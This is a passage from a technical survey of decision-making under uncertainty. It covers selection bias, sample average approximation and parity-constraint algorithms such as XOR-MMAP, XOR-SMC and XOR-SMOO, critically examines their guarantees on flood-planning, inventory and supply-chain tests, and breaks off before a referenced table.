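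But the selection effect does lead to bad choices when noisy options compete with one whose value the agent knows. Suppose a car considers 100 gaps in traffic, each with a collision probability of 0.03, so that moving into any of them is worth −0.53. It runs 200 simulations per gap and moves if fewer than 1 in 51 end in a collision. A single gap passes by luck about 15% of the time. Among 100 gaps, at least one almost certainly passes, so the car moves when it should yield. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem in systems that optimise against a learned model. The search favours decisions whose value the model overestimates, even if the model is accurate on its training data.

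A guarantee that covers every action at once removes the problem. To keep the chance of a wrong move at 1% over all 100 gaps, the car can allow each gap a failure probability of 0.0001. The test then needs 466 runs per gap without a simulated collision, instead of 233.

Smith and Winkler's remedy combines each estimate with a prior distribution over true values, which pulls noisier estimates further towards the prior mean. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 3 becomes 0.3, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 becomes 1, so the second option now ranks higher. The correction removes the disappointment on average if the prior is right, but it gives no worst-case guarantee. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that corrections that remove bias usually increase variance, which makes it harder to tell whether the selected option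 beats the current default.

### Computational error and model error

So far p has been the probability in the agent's model. The regret that matters in the world also depends on how well the model describes it. Pelissier (2026), in *Probabilistic Output-Space Multimodal Alignment for Biological Foundation Models*, separates the two for the task of choosing, from N candidates such as antibodies, the one most likely to meet its targets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the success probability lost by the choice is at most

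2ε_model + √(2D) + 2√(ln(2N/δ)/(2M)).

Here ε_model is the largest difference between a success probability in the model and in reality, D is the largest KL divergence caused by simplifying the posterior, and M is the number of independent samples per candidate. The proof adds the three errors using the triangle inequality and applies the 2ε result to the total.

With 100 candidates, a million samples per candidate and δ = 0.01, sampling contributes 0.0045. If D is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the simplified posterior contributes 0.001. A model that is off by 0.05 contributes 0.1, which more computing cannot reduce. Pelissier stresses that the fitted posterior does not determine ε_model. Bounding ε_model requires validation against outside data or a statistical guarantee that itself assumes a correct type of model.

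More data can shrink the model error, though often slowly. Hong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Contextual Decision Making*, bound the regret of a system that learns a distribution from past cases, generates m scenarios from it, and picks the action with the lowest average cost. One part of the bound is proportional to the error of the learned distribution. The other falls as 1/√m, so four times as many scenarios halve the second part. They also study methods that estimate expected cost as a weighted average of past costs, without learning a distribution. If the weights are never negative, which keeps the optimisation simple, the worst-case regret falls no faster than n^(−4/(d+4)) for n past cases and d context variables. With ten context variables, halving this limit takes about 11 times as much data.

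Adding up the largest errors can overstate the regret, because errors that two actions share do not affect their order. If a car's estimate of road grip is wrong, two routes over the same surface may look better or worse by the same amount. Pelissier's second bound uses only the uncertainty in the difference between two actions' utilities, and assumes that this difference is normally distributed. If the estimated difference is twice its standard deviation, the expected regret from a single alternative is less than 1% of that standard deviation.

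Computational and model errors can also cancel, so better inference does not always lead to a better decision. Suppose the real collision probability is 0.01, the model's is 0.03, and a crude approximation returns 0.01. The car correctly overtakes, but with exact inference it would have yielded. If the real probability were 0.1 instead, overtaking on the same crude answer would lose 4.1 in expectation compared with yielding, and either exact inference or a correct model would have prevented the mistake. An agent cannot count on errors cancelling, so if it has a justified limit on the model error, it should add that limit to the computed upper bound before comparing the result with the break-even point. With a limit of 0.01, the car should overtake only if the computed bound is below 0.0096.

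## Choosing the best action and estimating its value in one computation

A car that compares 100 gaps in traffic can estimate the risk of each one separately. Many decisions combine several smaller choices, and the number of possible actions then grows exponentially. Suppose a town can reinforce any of 100 road crossings before the flood season. Let x list the crossings it reinforces and y the crossings that a flood would wash out if nobody reinforced them. Let w(x, y) be the probability of y if ambulances can still reach the hospital under plan x, and 0 if they cannot. The town wants to find

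max over x of Σ over y of w(x, y).

Researchers call this problem marginal MAP because solving it means finding the best setting of some variables after summing out, or marginalising, the others. Maximising an expected utility has the same form.

Deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP^PP-complete, according to *Solving Marginal MAP Problems with NP Oracles and Parity Constraints* (Xue, Ermon and colleagues, 2016). NP^PP is NP with a counting oracle. A computer could check a proposed plan quickly only if the oracle supplied the plan's value. Marginal MAP stays NP-hard even on tree-shaped models, where maximising or summing over all the variables is fast. The sum has to come before the maximum, and summing out y can link decisions that had no direct connection.

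The town cannot evaluate every plan one by one, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that evaluated a million per second would need 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Making the estimates reliable is a much smaller problem. Cutting the failure probability of each from 0.01 to 0.01/2¹⁰⁰ takes only about 16 times as many repeats, because the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability. A search that moves from plan to plan using rough estimates is subject to the selection effect described in the previous section, and it gives no assurance about the plans it never reaches. Planning for the most likely scenario doesn't work either, because that scenario may be a year without floods, in which every plan does equally well.

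### Sample average approximation

A common approach, sample average approximation (SAA), is to draw N scenarios from the distribution of y and look for the plan with the highest average utility over them. This replaces the sum over all scenarios with a short one, so an integer-programming solver can search over the plans.

With independent scenarios, SAA has a guarantee. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that x* is the best plan, and that some other plan is worse by more than ε. The worse plan can win only if its sample average is at least as high as that of x*. In each scenario the difference between the two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality this happens with probability at most e^(−Nε²/2). The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With |X| plans, the chance that any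 plan this bad wins is therefore at most |X|e^(−Nε²/2), which is at most δ if

N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(|X|/δ).

For 2¹⁰⁰ plans, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 14,800 scenarios. For 2¹⁰ plans it gives about 2,300. *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2003) gives a similar formula for an exact solver, N ≥ 3σ² ln(|X|/δ)/ε². Here σ² is the largest variance of the difference in utility between an inadequate plan and the best one. Testing every plan on the same scenarios keeps this variance low. If each inadequate plan gives the same result as the best plan in at least 80% of scenarios, σ² is at most 0.2 and about 4,400 scenarios are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ plans. Shapiro considers even this formula too conservative for practical use, but it shows that N grows with the logarithm of the number of plans.

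Choosing the best action can be hard even when there are few actions. Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, give an example with three. A rare event has probability 1/1,000. A gamble gains 1 normally and loses 1,998 if the event happens. An insurance policy costs 2 normally and pays 999 if the event happens. Both have an expected value of −0.999, so the third action, doing nothing, is best. If the event is missing from the sample, the gamble looks best. If it occurs at least once among 500 or fewer scenarios, the insurance looks best. Sample average approximation therefore never chooses correctly with a sample of that size.

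Kleywegt and Shapiro use the selection effect to check a chosen plan's regret. They solve several SAA problems with separate samples and average the optimal values. This estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best plan's true value. They then evaluate the chosen plan on a large fresh sample and subtract the result from the first estimate. If the two estimates are 0.84 and 0.81, the estimated regret is 0.03, which is on average at least as high as the true regret. Both estimates have sampling error, so the check needs a margin for it.

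### When the samples come from a random walk

The proof requires independent draws from the true distribution, which are hard to get when crossings in the same valley tend to flood together. Planners therefore often use an MCMC sampler.

Suppose floods hit either the northern valley or the southern one, each with probability 0.5, and the walk starts in the north and almost never crosses over. Every sampled scenario is then a northern flood. SAA picks a plan that works in all northern floods and no southern ones, and estimates its value as 1 when the true value is 0.5. If another plan works in 90% of floods in either valley, the regret is 0.4. Drawing more scenarios doesn't help until the walk has mixed. *Large Deviation Bounds for Markov Chain Sample Average Approximation via Weak Convergence* (2020) studies SAA with samples from such a walk as the number of samples becomes large, so it gives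 no assurance about a run much shorter than the mixing time.

A sampler with a constant-factor guarantee, such as PAWS, avoids this problem. If it draws every scenario with a probability within a factor c of its true probability, the expected value of any non-negative utility is also within a factor c of its true value. Apart from sampling error, the chosen plan is then worth at least 1/c² times as much as the best plan.

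*XOR-Sampling for Network Design with Correlated Stochastic Events* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2017) compared a parity-based sampler of this kind with Gibbs sampling on flood planning for ambulance services. The road networks were real, but the correlations between failures were artificial. The smaller network had 20 vulnerable crossings, few enough to compute the exact value of every chosen plan. The parity-based sampler's plans were as good or better in most cases and varied less between repeated runs. With a budget of 10% of the full cost, however, Gibbs sampling sometimes had the higher average, though its results were unstable.

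The larger network had 81 vulnerable crossings. By the bound above, about 12,000 independent scenarios would keep the regret within 10% of the utility range. With 20 ambulance centres, the solver took about two and a half hours for 30 scenarios and did not finish 50 in four hours. The better plans are evidence that good samples help, but with so few samples, neither version had a useful worst-case guarantee.

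### XOR-MMAP

Xue and colleagues' algorithm, XOR-MMAP, builds the parity-constraint test used for counting into the search over plans and does not use sampling.

We first assume that w is always 0 or 1, so the value of a plan is the number of scenarios in which it works. The algorithm then has four steps.

1. It makes T copies of the hidden variables y and adds k random parity constraints to each copy, drawn separately.
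2. It asks the solver for a single plan x, together with a scenario for each copy that satisfies that copy's constraints, so that x works in as many copies as possible.
3. The test passes if x works in more than half of the copies.
4. It repeats the test with more constraints and reports 2ᵏ for the largest k that passes, along with the plan found there.

All the copies share the same x, but each has its own y. If a plan works in many scenarios, some of those scenarios probably satisfy the constraints in most copies.

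The copies are necessary because the solver chooses x after the constraints are fixed. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which plan x works only in the scenario y = x, so every plan has a value of 1. With one copy and 100 variables, the solver can take any y that satisfies the constraints and set x equal to it. The test therefore passes until there are nearly 100 constraints, which suggests a value close to 2¹⁰⁰.

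A few copies are not enough to fix this. If x must work in two out of three copies, it has to satisfy 2k parity constraints. With 100 variables, such an x usually exists until k is close to 50, so the estimate is around 2⁵⁰ when the true value is 1.

### How many copies the guarantee needs

Consider a plan that works in fewer than 2ᵏ scenarios. By the threshold lemma with a slack of 3, no scenario survives k + 3 constraints in a given copy with probability at least 41/49. The copies have independent constraints. By Hoeffding's inequality, the plan passes in more than half of them with probability at most

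e^(−2T(1/2 − 8/49)²) = e^(−0.2268T).

With 100 binary decision variables there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ such plans. By the union bound, the probability that any of them passes is at most 2¹⁰⁰e^(−0.2268T). This is below 0.01 when T is at least 326, whereas a single plan would need 21 copies. The bound covers every such plan at once, so it holds for whichever one the solver picks after seeing the constraints.

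Suppose the best plan works in 2⁴⁰ scenarios. It almost certainly passes with 37 constraints, so the largest k that passes is at least 37. Any plan that passes with 37 or more constraints works in at least 2³⁴ scenarios, so the returned plan is within a factor of 64 of the best. If the best value is not a power of 2, rounding can loosen this bound by up to another factor of 2. The bound must also hold for every k the algorithm tries. With 100 hidden variables and a failure probability of 0.0001 per test, T rises to 347.

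Xue and colleagues' general guarantee is a factor of 2^(2c) for a slack of c, which is 16 for a slack of 2. At that slack, the lemma's success probability is only 5/9, and the same calculation requires about 12,000 copies. Using the more careful bound of 3/4 reduces this to 592. With 100 hidden variables, the single combined problem would have 59,200 copied variables and, near k = 40, more than 23,000 parity constraints. For unequal weights, the algorithm adds variables, as PAWS does, which increases the factor from 16 to 48.

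Raising the pass mark reduces the number of copies needed. Only the chance of passing a bad plan needs the union bound, because the other error, failing the best plan, involves a single plan. With a slack of 3 and a pass mark of 70% instead of 50%, 129 copies keep the chance of each kind of error below 1% in a single test. Xue and colleagues describe this option and a binary search over k.

If the best plan keeps the hospital within reach with probability 0.96, a factor of 16 still allows the algorithm to choose a plan that does so with probability 0.06. Joining 30 copies of the model, as in ordinary counting, would tighten the factor to about 1.1, but the solver would then need nearly 18,000 copies of y at the careful bound. Once the algorithm has chosen a plan, an ordinary counter such as ApproxMC can estimate its value accurately, which corrects the reported value but does not improve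 the choice.

If the solver runs out of time, the method still gives a lower bound, as in ordinary counting. A plan that passes with k constraints works in at least 2^(k−3) scenarios, except with probability δ. The time-out removes only the guarantee that the plan is close to the best.

### Tests of XOR-MMAP

Xue and colleagues used far fewer copies in their experiments than the factor-16 guarantee requires, and they say they accepted a looser bound to save computation. The first experiment used random formulas with 20 decision variables and 40 hidden ones, and settings that guarantee a factor of 1,024, which by their formula takes about 24 copies. The median test took seconds.

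XOR-MMAP, SAA with 10,000 samples, and mixed belief propagation (a variational method) did equally well on easy formulas. On formulas with more than 20 clauses, belief propagation typically returned a decision with no solutions, and SAA did the same on those with more than 60. XOR-MMAP still found decisions with more than 2²⁰ solutions on these harder formulas.

The second experiment used Ising models on a 12 × 12 grid, with three copies, an hour of computing time and 4 GB of memory. SAA used 1,000 samples, the most that fit in memory. XOR-MMAP had the best median result in all six settings. On 10 × 10 grids, where an exact solver could find the true optimum, the median gap between XOR-MMAP and the optimum was a factor of about 2, while the other two methods were off by about ten orders of magnitude.

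The strong guarantee does not apply to the tested program, which performed well but used three copies, and three copies give almost no worst-case guarantee. In the setting with the fewest decision variables (29 of the 144), a two-out-of-three vote needs a slack of 19 to bring the union bound below 0.01. The guaranteed factor is then 2³⁸, or about 270 billion, even before the allowance for unequal weights.

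Two other tests had more mixed results. In one, each method had to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. SAA mostly produced a faint dot, but belief propagation did about as well as XOR-MMAP. In the other, each method bought nodes in a network to help an effect spread to a target, and the effect was more likely to reach the target with XOR-MMAP's choices than with SAA's.

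### XOR-SGD and its assumptions

Some decisions are amounts, such as how much of each material to stock, and have convex costs. A cost is convex if a weighted average of two decisions never costs more than the same weighted average of their costs. Moving downhill then leads to the global optimum, so the remaining difficulty is computing the slope of the expected cost, which is a sum over exponentially many scenarios.

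Ding and Xue (2021), in *XOR-SGD*, estimate this slope with a PAWS-type sampler. At each step their algorithm draws N scenarios, averages the gradients of the cost, and moves a distance proportional to t in the opposite direction. After K steps it returns the average of the decisions it visited. Ordinary proofs for this method, stochastic gradient descent, assume that the gradient estimate is correct on average. Ding and Xue assume instead that its positive and negative parts are each within a factor c of the true ones on average, with c at most √2. Their theorem says that the expected excess cost over the optimum is at most

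cD²/(2tK) + tS/N.

D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and S bounds the size and variance of the gradients. More steps shrink the first term, and more samples per step shrink the second. The theorem also requires the cost function to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the step size t to be at most (2 − c²)/(Lc).

The sampler does not generally satisfy the assumption about gradients. Suppose demand for a material is either 0 or 10 units, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and each unit of surplus or shortage costs 1. For any stock between 0 and 10, the slope of the expected cost is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so the manager should stock less. A sampler that is off by a factor of 1.23 can reverse the two probabilities. The estimated slope is then −0.1, and the algorithm increases the stock to 10, where the expected cost is 5.5, compared with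 4.5 for a stock of 0.

The sampler's factor applies to the gradient only if no entry of the gradient changes sign between scenarios. At an unconstrained optimum, each entry averages to zero, so without sign changes it would have to be zero in every scenario. The same decision would then be best in every scenario, so the manager would not need probabilities to choose it.

Another gap in the proof is that it assumes the slope in a variable is negative whenever that variable is below its optimal value. This is true if the cost is a sum of separate costs for each variable, but it can be false if the variables interact. For example, the convex cost x² + y² + 1.8xy has its optimum at (0, 0). At (1, −0.5), y is below its optimal value, but the slope in y is +0.8. With c = √2, one of the inequalities the proof relies on is false at this point.

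A weaker guarantee holds despite these objections. The sampler draws from a fixed distribution Q, so the gradients are correct on average for the problem with Q in place of the true distribution, and ordinary convergence results apply to that problem. If costs are never negative, Q changes each expected cost by at most a factor c, so the solution's true expected cost is at most c² times the true minimum, or twice the minimum when c = √2.

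### XOR-PGD and the inventory and road tests

Real decisions usually have constraints, such as limited storage space or a budget. Ding and Xue handle these with penalties but prove no convergence rate for that version. *Provable Constrained Stochastic Convex Optimization with XOR-Projected Gradient Descent* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents XOR-PGD, which adds a projection after each step to move the decision to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints.

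Its theorem makes the same assumption about gradients and reuses the faulty inequality. It also requires strong convexity, meaning the cost curves upwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere. The excess cost after K steps is then at most B(1 + ln K)/(2μK), where B depends on the gradients and on c. An improved version uses larger steps and gives later decisions more weight, which lowers the bound to 2B/(μ(K + 1)), about half as large at K = 1,000.

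Both papers test their algorithms on the same two problems and compare them with gradient descent that uses scenarios from Gibbs sampling, belief propagation or a chained form of belief propagation. In the inventory problem, a manager orders up to 100 materials with correlated demands and pays extra for shortages and surplus stock. XOR-SGD reduced costs by about 10% on average, using 100 samples per step while the other methods used 10,000. With 50 materials, it did better with 60 samples than Gibbs sampling did with 20,000, and took 5.5 minutes instead of 17.

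In the road problem, a planner spends a budget on improving roads to shorten the expected travel time of a random walk through a network that floods may damage. The networks had 502 or 1,562 edges, of which 20 or 80 were vulnerable. XOR-SGD shortened the travel time by more than 5% on average. On one of the smaller networks, XOR-SGD with 40 samples gave a better result than Gibbs sampling with 20,000, and each step took 100 seconds instead of 150. Each method could run for at most ten hours on one processor core, enough time for about 360 of the 2,000 planned steps with XOR-SGD and about 240 with Gibbs sampling, so part of the advantage may come from the additional steps.

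None of these tests meets the conditions of the theorems. In both papers, the researchers set the sampler's factor to √2, for which the XOR-SGD theorem allows no step size above zero, but the steps started at 0.1 for inventory and 1 for roads. Each material's demand takes only two values, so the expected inventory cost is piecewise linear and therefore neither smooth nor strongly convex. The researchers also evaluated every final decision with an exact counter, which limited the tests to models where exact inference for a single decision was still possible.

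The table shows the inventory results for the improved XOR-PGD at the full storage limit.

| Number of materials | Saving against Gibbs sampling | Saving against XOR-SGD | Constraints met by XOR-SGD | Constraints met by improved XOR-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 1.5% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 14.5% | 1.2% | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 20.3% | 10.3% | 80.9% | 91.7% |

On the road networks, the improved version saved more than 3% on average against XOR-SGD and more than 9% against the other methods.

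Every entry in the last column of the table should be 100%. A projected decision always satisfies the constraints, and so does an average of such decisions, because the permitted set is convex. But with 100 materials, about one solution in twelve broke a constraint. Either the program did not project exactly, or the check counted tiny rounding errors as violations.

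## Decisions that must keep a probability above or below a threshold

A budget holds or fails as soon as a town has chosen its plan, but a safety requirement usually concerns a probability. The town may want the cheapest plan that keeps the chance of a flood cutting off the hospital below 0.002. Such a requirement is a chance constraint. In the standard form given in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), the decision x must satisfy

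P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − r,

where ξ stands for the uncertain quantities, f is above zero when something goes wrong, and r is the permitted risk. *Chance-Constrained Set Multicover Problem* (2024) lists uses in finance, healthcare, power systems and transport.

A limit can apply to the probability of each bad event separately or to the probability that at least one of them happens. If two hospitals are each allowed a 0.002 chance of being cut off by floods, the chance that at least one is cut off may be as high as 0.004. Limits of 0.001 each keep that chance within 0.002, but they are stricter than necessary if the same floods cut off both hospitals.

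### Samples and safe approximations

Sample average approximation handles a chance constraint by replacing the probability with the share of sampled scenarios in which the plan fails. With 500 scenarios and a limit of 0.002, a plan passes if it fails in at most one scenario. A plan with a true risk of 0.004, twice the limit, passes this test 41% of the time. The optimiser picks the cheapest plan that passes, so it favours plans that spend less on safety and happen to fail in few of the sampled scenarios.

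If the town can draw independent scenarios, it can remove the problem with a stricter test, which accepts a plan only if it fails in none of N scenarios. A plan with a risk of 0.002 or more passes this test with probability at most 0.998ᴺ. By the union bound, with about 37,000 scenarios, the chance that any such plan passes is below 1%, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰ plans. With that many scenarios, a plan with a risk of one in a million passes 96% of the time, but one with a risk of 0.001 almost never passes.

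The other common approach is a safe approximation, which *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes as a deterministic condition strong enough to imply the chance constraint. One example limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of f over the worst share r of outcomes. Suppose an ambulance arrives 5 minutes before its deadline with probability 0.999 and 10 minutes after it with probability 0.001. This meets a limit of 0.002 on the probability of being late. But the worst 0.2% of outcomes are half late arrivals and half early ones, and average 2.5 minutes late, so the plan fails the CVaR condition. It would pass if the late arrivals were only 4 minutes late, even though the chance constraint doesn't depend on how late the ambulance is.

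A CVaR condition is safe only if the planner can compute the average. According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)*, estimating CVaR from samples may not give a safe approximation.

### Satisfiability modulo counting

Some requirements combine probabilities with logic. The town might want to reinforce at most ten crossings and keep either the northern or the southern hospital within reach with probability at least 0.9. Satisfiability modulo counting (SMC) expresses such problems as a logical formula φ(x, b). The variables x describe the plan, and each switch bᵢ is true exactly when a count or probability reaches its threshold:

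bᵢ ⇔ (Σ over yᵢ of fᵢ(x, yᵢ)) ≥ 2^(qᵢ).

In the example, φ requires at most ten reinforced crossings and at least one true switch. Satisfiability modulo counting (SMC) is NP^PP-complete, like marginal MAP. Fredrikson and Jha introduced a version of it in 2014 to analyse privacy.

Li, Jiang and Xue (2024) extend the parity-constraint method to these formulas in *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting for Symbolic and Statistical AI Integration*. Their algorithm, XOR-SMC, copies the hidden variables as XOR-MMAP does, but uses the solver to find one plan and one setting of the switches that satisfy φ and pass in most copies. They pass in a copy only if, for every true switch, some scenario satisfies fᵢ along with qᵢ random parity constraints.

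The guarantee has a slack c. If some plan satisfies the formula with every threshold raised by a factor of 2ᶜ, XOR-SMC returns "true" with probability at least 1 − η. If no plan satisfies it even with every threshold lowered by that factor, XOR-SMC returns "false" with the same probability. If neither condition holds, either answer is possible. The proof also implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, any plan the solver returns meets the lowered thresholds.

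For k probability conditions, the slack must be at least log₂(k + 1) + 1, because a copy counts only if all its conditions pass. With 100 decision variables, one condition and η = 0.01, the theorem requires about 12,000 copies at a slack of 2 and 247 at a slack of 3. Three conditions need a slack of at least 3, and the formula then gives about 365,000 copies at a slack of 3 and about 380 at a slack of 4.

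### Tests of XOR-SMC

Li and colleagues tested XOR-SMC on choosing five emergency shelters in Hawaii to maximize the number of routes to them from three residential areas. They compared it with three local searches that estimated the number of routes by sampling. On the largest map, with 388 locations, XOR-SMC took 0.16 hours, and the local searches took 0.42 to 6.97 hours. The shelters it chose also had orders of magnitude more routes.

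In the other test, the buyers in a wheat supply chain choose suppliers before random disasters break some of the links. The table shows average production over 10,000 simulated disasters on the real 44-firm network.

| Share of links at risk | XOR-SMC | Best of five sampling methods | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 232.2 | 200.2 | 237 |
| 20% | 210.2 | 169.0 | 226 |
| 30% | 147.8 | 132.9 | 235 |

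XOR-SMC found its plans in under 100 seconds, while the sampling methods, each working with only 100 sampled disasters, used their full two hours.

Both tests used two copies, far fewer than the theorem requires. There are about 180 million ways to place up to five shelters on the smallest map. With that many plans, the union bound requires a slack of 18 for a 1% failure probability, even if a plan has to pass in both copies. That slack allows a plan to miss its threshold by a factor of about 260,000. The supply-chain program also rounded each conditional probability up to the next multiple of 1/15, so a disaster with a probability of 0.002 counted as 0.067. That error may be tolerable for comparing production plans but not for enforcing a limit of 0.002.

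### Exact answers from Koco-SMC

An exact solver avoids both the slack and the failure probability. The simplest kind uses a satisfiability solver to find a complete plan, computes the plan's probability exactly, and rules the plan out if it misses the threshold. If no plan meets the threshold, this method must check every plan that satisfies the logical constraints.

Koco-SMC, which Li, Jiang and Xue (2025) present in *An Exact Solver for Satisfiability Modulo Counting with Probabilistic Circuits*, rejects whole groups of plans at once. It first compiles the probability model into a circuit of sums and products. As the solver fixes decisions one by one, Koco-SMC computes an upper and a lower bound on the final probability:

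- An input for a fixed decision has its actual value.
- An input for an open decision has the higher of its two possible values in the upper bound and the lower one in the lower bound.
- An input for a hidden variable that the model sums out has the value 1.
- Each product or weighted sum combines the bounds of its inputs.

If the upper bound is below the required probability, no completion of the plan can reach it. The solver records a clause forbidding the current combination of decisions, then backtracks. In one example, a delivery route needs two open roads and must be usable with probability at least 0.5. After the solver chooses the first road, the upper bound is 0.1, so it drops the route without considering the second.

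The bounds can be loose while decisions are open. Suppose the weather is dry or stormy with equal probability, and an open yes/no decision has input values of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" in dry weather, and 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no" in a storm. The upper bound is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, because it uses "yes" in dry weather and "no" in a storm. The true values are 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no", so the bound is valid but too high, as with mini-buckets. When all the decisions are fixed, both bounds equal the exact probability.

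The main test combined map-colouring formulas with 50 probability models from inference competitions, giving 1,350 problems. Koco-SMC solved 45% of them within 10 seconds and 85% within three hours. The other exact solvers needed about three hours to solve 45%. Tracking the bounds made Koco-SMC about ten times faster on problems that took around ten minutes. Its advantage over the other solvers was largest when no plan met the threshold, because they then had to enumerate all the candidates.

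Koco-SMC also solved more problems than the approximate methods, including XOR-SMC with three copies. On hard problems the difference was 40% of instances, even though Li and colleagues counted an approximate method as successful if any of five runs gave a correct answer.

The method works only if the compiled circuit fits in memory, and some models have no small circuit. When compilation succeeds, keeping a probability below a threshold is no harder than keeping it above one. In a delivery test with up to 24 stops, the chance of heavy traffic had to stay below a threshold. A solver can reject a partial route as soon as the lower bound on that chance reaches the threshold. Koco-SMC was the fastest exact solver in this test, which tightened the threshold in steps of 0.01. Finding routes with a risk below 0.002 would require finer steps.

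### XOR-SMOO and the trade-off between objectives

A planner may not know where to set each threshold. Strengthening one road may help in winter and another in summer, so the town may want to see the trade-offs before choosing. A plan is on the Pareto frontier if no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. XOR-SMOO, which Li and colleagues presented in April 2026, approximates this frontier when each objective is a sum over exponentially many scenarios.

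The algorithm builds a grid of thresholds for the objectives, with each threshold twice the previous one. At every grid point, it checks whether a single plan can reach all the thresholds. Two objectives with 100 hidden variables each require 101 × 101 = 10,201 checks. If a solver could do these checks exactly, the plans at the edge of the achievable region would be within a factor of 2 of the frontier.

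XOR-SMOO answers each question with parity constraints and majority votes, so a "yes" or "no" is uninformative within a band around the frontier. With a slack of l*, the algorithm reliably finds a plan if some plan exceeds every threshold by a factor of 2^(l*), but the plan it finds may miss the thresholds by the same factor. Rounding to the grid adds a factor of 2, so the plans are within 2^(2l* + 1) of the frontier. In the paper's notation, ε = l* + 1 and the factor is 2^(2ε − 1), which is 32 at the smallest permitted value, ε = 3. Unlike in XOR-SMC, the slack doesn't have to increase with the number of objectives, because each objective has its own vote.

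Joining T copies of the problem, as in ordinary counting, reduces the factor from 32 to 2^(5/T). For unequal weights, the algorithm also rounds each weight using b extra binary variables. The theorem then gives 2^(5/T + ζ), where

ζ = log₂(1 + (U − L)/(2^(5/T) × L × 2ᵇ))

for the objective where this is largest, and U and L are its largest and smallest weights. If L is zero, ζ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is the case in the researchers' own road test, where any scenario that cuts off the destination has weight zero.

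Bounding the rounding loss separately restores the guarantee. With m hidden variables and L = 0, rounding lowers the total by at most 2^(m − b) × U. If m = 50 and no weight exceeds 1, 63 extra variables (b = 63) keep this loss below 0.00013. Apart from that loss, the factor is again 2^(5/T).

### The road and supply-chain tests

For the road test, the researchers used street maps around Central Park in New York and fitted the probabilities of snow, wind, heat and heavy rain to weather records. A plan could strengthen up to 10% of the road segments. The objectives were the probabilities that a destination stayed reachable in summer and in winter. The largest map had 509 junctions, 1,044 segments and 50 possible disruptions. The supply-chain test compared the number of possible delivery patterns with the total length of the routes. Li and colleagues gave XOR-SMOO and five evolutionary algorithms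 an hour per run and averaged the results of five runs.

The table shows two measures on normalised scales. The gap is the average distance from a reference frontier to the nearest plan found, so lower is better. The area is the part of the objective space that the plans dominate, so higher is better. "Best other" is the best evolutionary algorithm on each measure.

| Problem | Gap, XOR-SMOO | Gap, best other | Area, XOR-SMOO | Area, best other |
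|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 500 m radius | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.796 | 0.787 |
| Roads, 1,000 m | 0.045 | 0.154 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Roads, 1,500 m | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.921 | 0.894 |
| Supply chain, 7 hubs | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.248 | 0.215 |
| Supply chain, 14 hubs | 0.001 | 0.155 | 0.106 | 0.037 |
| Supply chain, 16 hubs | below 0.000001 | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.004 |

XOR-SMOO covered the range of trade-offs much better, but on the roads its advantage in area was small. The reference frontier consists of the best plans that any of the methods found, because nobody could compute the true frontier. The near-zero gap in the last row therefore means that XOR-SMOO found nearly all of these plans, though they may not be optimal.

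The evolutionary algorithms had to evaluate every candidate plan with an exact counter. The researchers chose problems on which this takes up to about ten minutes per plan, and at that rate an hour is enough for only six plans. XOR-SMOO added constraints until time ran out and kept the plans that passed with the most constraints, whereas its theorem assumes an answer at every grid point.

### What a constant factor says about safety

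A plan within a factor of 2 of the best may be good enough for production or the number of escape routes, but that guarantee is nearly worthless for safety. If the best plan keeps the hospital reachable with probability 0.999, a factor-2 guarantee ensures only that the chosen plan does so with probability at least 0.4995.

XOR-SMC's own guarantee is weaker still. Suppose a plan is safe in all of 2ᵐ equally likely scenarios. With a slack of 2, the theorem guarantees that the plan passes with m − 2 constraints, but passing with m − 2 constraints guarantees only that at least 2^(m − 4) scenarios are safe. That is one sixteenth of the total, so the guarantee for a perfectly safe plan still allows a chance of harm as high as 15/16.

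Certifying a harm probability below 0.002 when the best plan's is 0.001 requires a factor of at most 0.999/0.998, or about 1.001. XOR-SMOO reaches this when 2^(5/T) is at most 1.001, which takes about 3,460 joined copies if the rounding is exact. The paper's recipe for a target factor gives about 6,920 copies, because it reserves half of the permitted error for rounding. Even if some plan carried no risk, certifying a harm probability below 0.002 would take about 1,730 copies.

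Each vote needs its own set of joined copies. At a slack of 2, with 100 decision variables, 100 hidden variables and a 1% failure probability, the paper's formula gives about 31,000 votes. The solver would then have to handle about 109 million copies of the 100 hidden variables, or 11 billion variables in all. The paper's size estimate for weighted problems gives about 24 times fewer votes, but that estimate corresponds to a slack of 3, which the paper's theorem does not use. At a slack of 3, the factor becomes 2^(7/T), and the problem still has more than six million copies.

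The parity constraints are also very long. Near the top of the grid, a single vote has more than 300,000 of them, each with about 170,000 variables. Zhao and colleagues found that even constraints much shorter than the standard length can produce problems that modern solvers cannot finish. If the town can draw independent scenarios, the earlier test with 37,000 scenarios is far more practical, as long as some affordable plan has a risk well below the limit.

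### "At least" and "at most"

A guarantee on the probability of harm itself would be much more useful. In the table, the true probability of harm is 0.001. The middle column shows the limit on this probability implied by a guarantee on the number of safe scenarios, and the last column shows the limit implied by the same guarantee on the number of harmful scenarios.

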